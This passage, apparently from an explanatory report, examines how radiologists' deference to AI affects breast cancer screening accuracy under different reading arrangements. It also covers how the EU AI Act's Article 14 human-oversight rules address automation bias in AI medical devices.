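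When the AI replaced a reader, only the third reader could see its output, which limited the damage from bad advice. Sensitivity stayed above that of existing practice until the third reader deferred to the AI in roughly 30% of disagreements. Third readers in Victoria correctly recall 97.5% of the cancers that reach them, so the AI's advice on cancers can improve their decisions only slightly but could worsen them considerably. This supports hiding the AI's opinion from the third reader, although third readers also wrongly recall many healthy women and could benefit from help with those cases.

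The AI's influence on readers mattered more when its scores determined how many people read each case, because every reader could see the output. If readers changed half of the disputed decisions, and only when the AI was right, sensitivity was 3.4 percentage points higher than in existing practice. If they deferred to the AI only when it was wrong, sensitivity fell to 73.1%. The results of MASAI, which also sorted cases by score, fit the more favourable scenario better.

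Deferring indiscriminately to the software improved results for radiologists working alone. The average radiologist had a sensitivity of 66.3%, and deferring to a program with a sensitivity of 75.0% brought the radiologist's sensitivity closer to the program's. A clinic with single reading may therefore benefit from deference that would harm a clinic with double reading. Deference is still risky if the software performs worse in the clinic than it did in testing.

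The simulation helps show which arrangements are fragile, but it cannot predict how readers would behave, because the researchers chose the rates at which readers gave way instead of measuring them. They also assumed that third readers would judge a case equally well whether a person or the AI had raised the concern. In ScreenTrustCAD, however, the panel was much less willing to recall a woman when only the AI had flagged her. If third readers in Victoria were similarly sceptical, some of the 33 extra cancers might go undetected.

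Results also depend on how a programme divides the work between AI and human readers. According to Sossavi and colleagues, sorting examinations by AI score reduced recalls by 11% on average. When AI served as an independent reader, the change in recalls ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, depending partly on how the programme settled disagreements. In Denmark, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated replacing either the first or the second reader with AI. Both options roughly halved the reading workload, but replacing the second readers lost more human skill because they were more experienced and more accurate.

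A programme can also use AI alone for the cases it rates as lowest risk. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022) examined a design in which radiologists read only the cases with AI scores between two thresholds. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which no radiologist read the low-risk examinations, about two-thirds of the total. The cancer detection rate rose by 15% and the recall rate by nearly as much.

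When AI alone reads some women's mammograms, it removes over-reliance in that group because there is no clinician to influence. But any cancer the AI misses goes undetected until symptoms or a later screen reveal it. The study is stronger evidence than a simulation that such a programme can work, but judging its safety would require counting interval cancers among the women whose mammograms no clinician read.

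### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's human-oversight rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of possible automation bias, or over-reliance on the system's output. Suppliers must also enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and overrule it.

The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that the EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover AI-enabled medical devices. The rules will apply to these devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL. Cooley reports that the delay comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Act also has a grace period, so some imaging software already on the market may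 not have to comply on that date.

A duty to make readers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. The mild warning in Kunar and Watson's experiment made readers aware of it but had no effect. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for focusing on suppliers and not adequately addressing design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A supplier can explain the risk in a manual or a tutorial, but the hospital decides how many examinations a radiologist must read in an hour and whether a second person checks them.

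Article 14 also allows safeguards built into the software, so suppliers could do more than warn readers, for example by hiding prompts until the reader has recorded an opinion. But the only bias Article 14 mentions is over-reliance. A reader who knows about automation bias and responds by dismissing correct prompts would meet the awareness requirement and still miss cancers that the software found.
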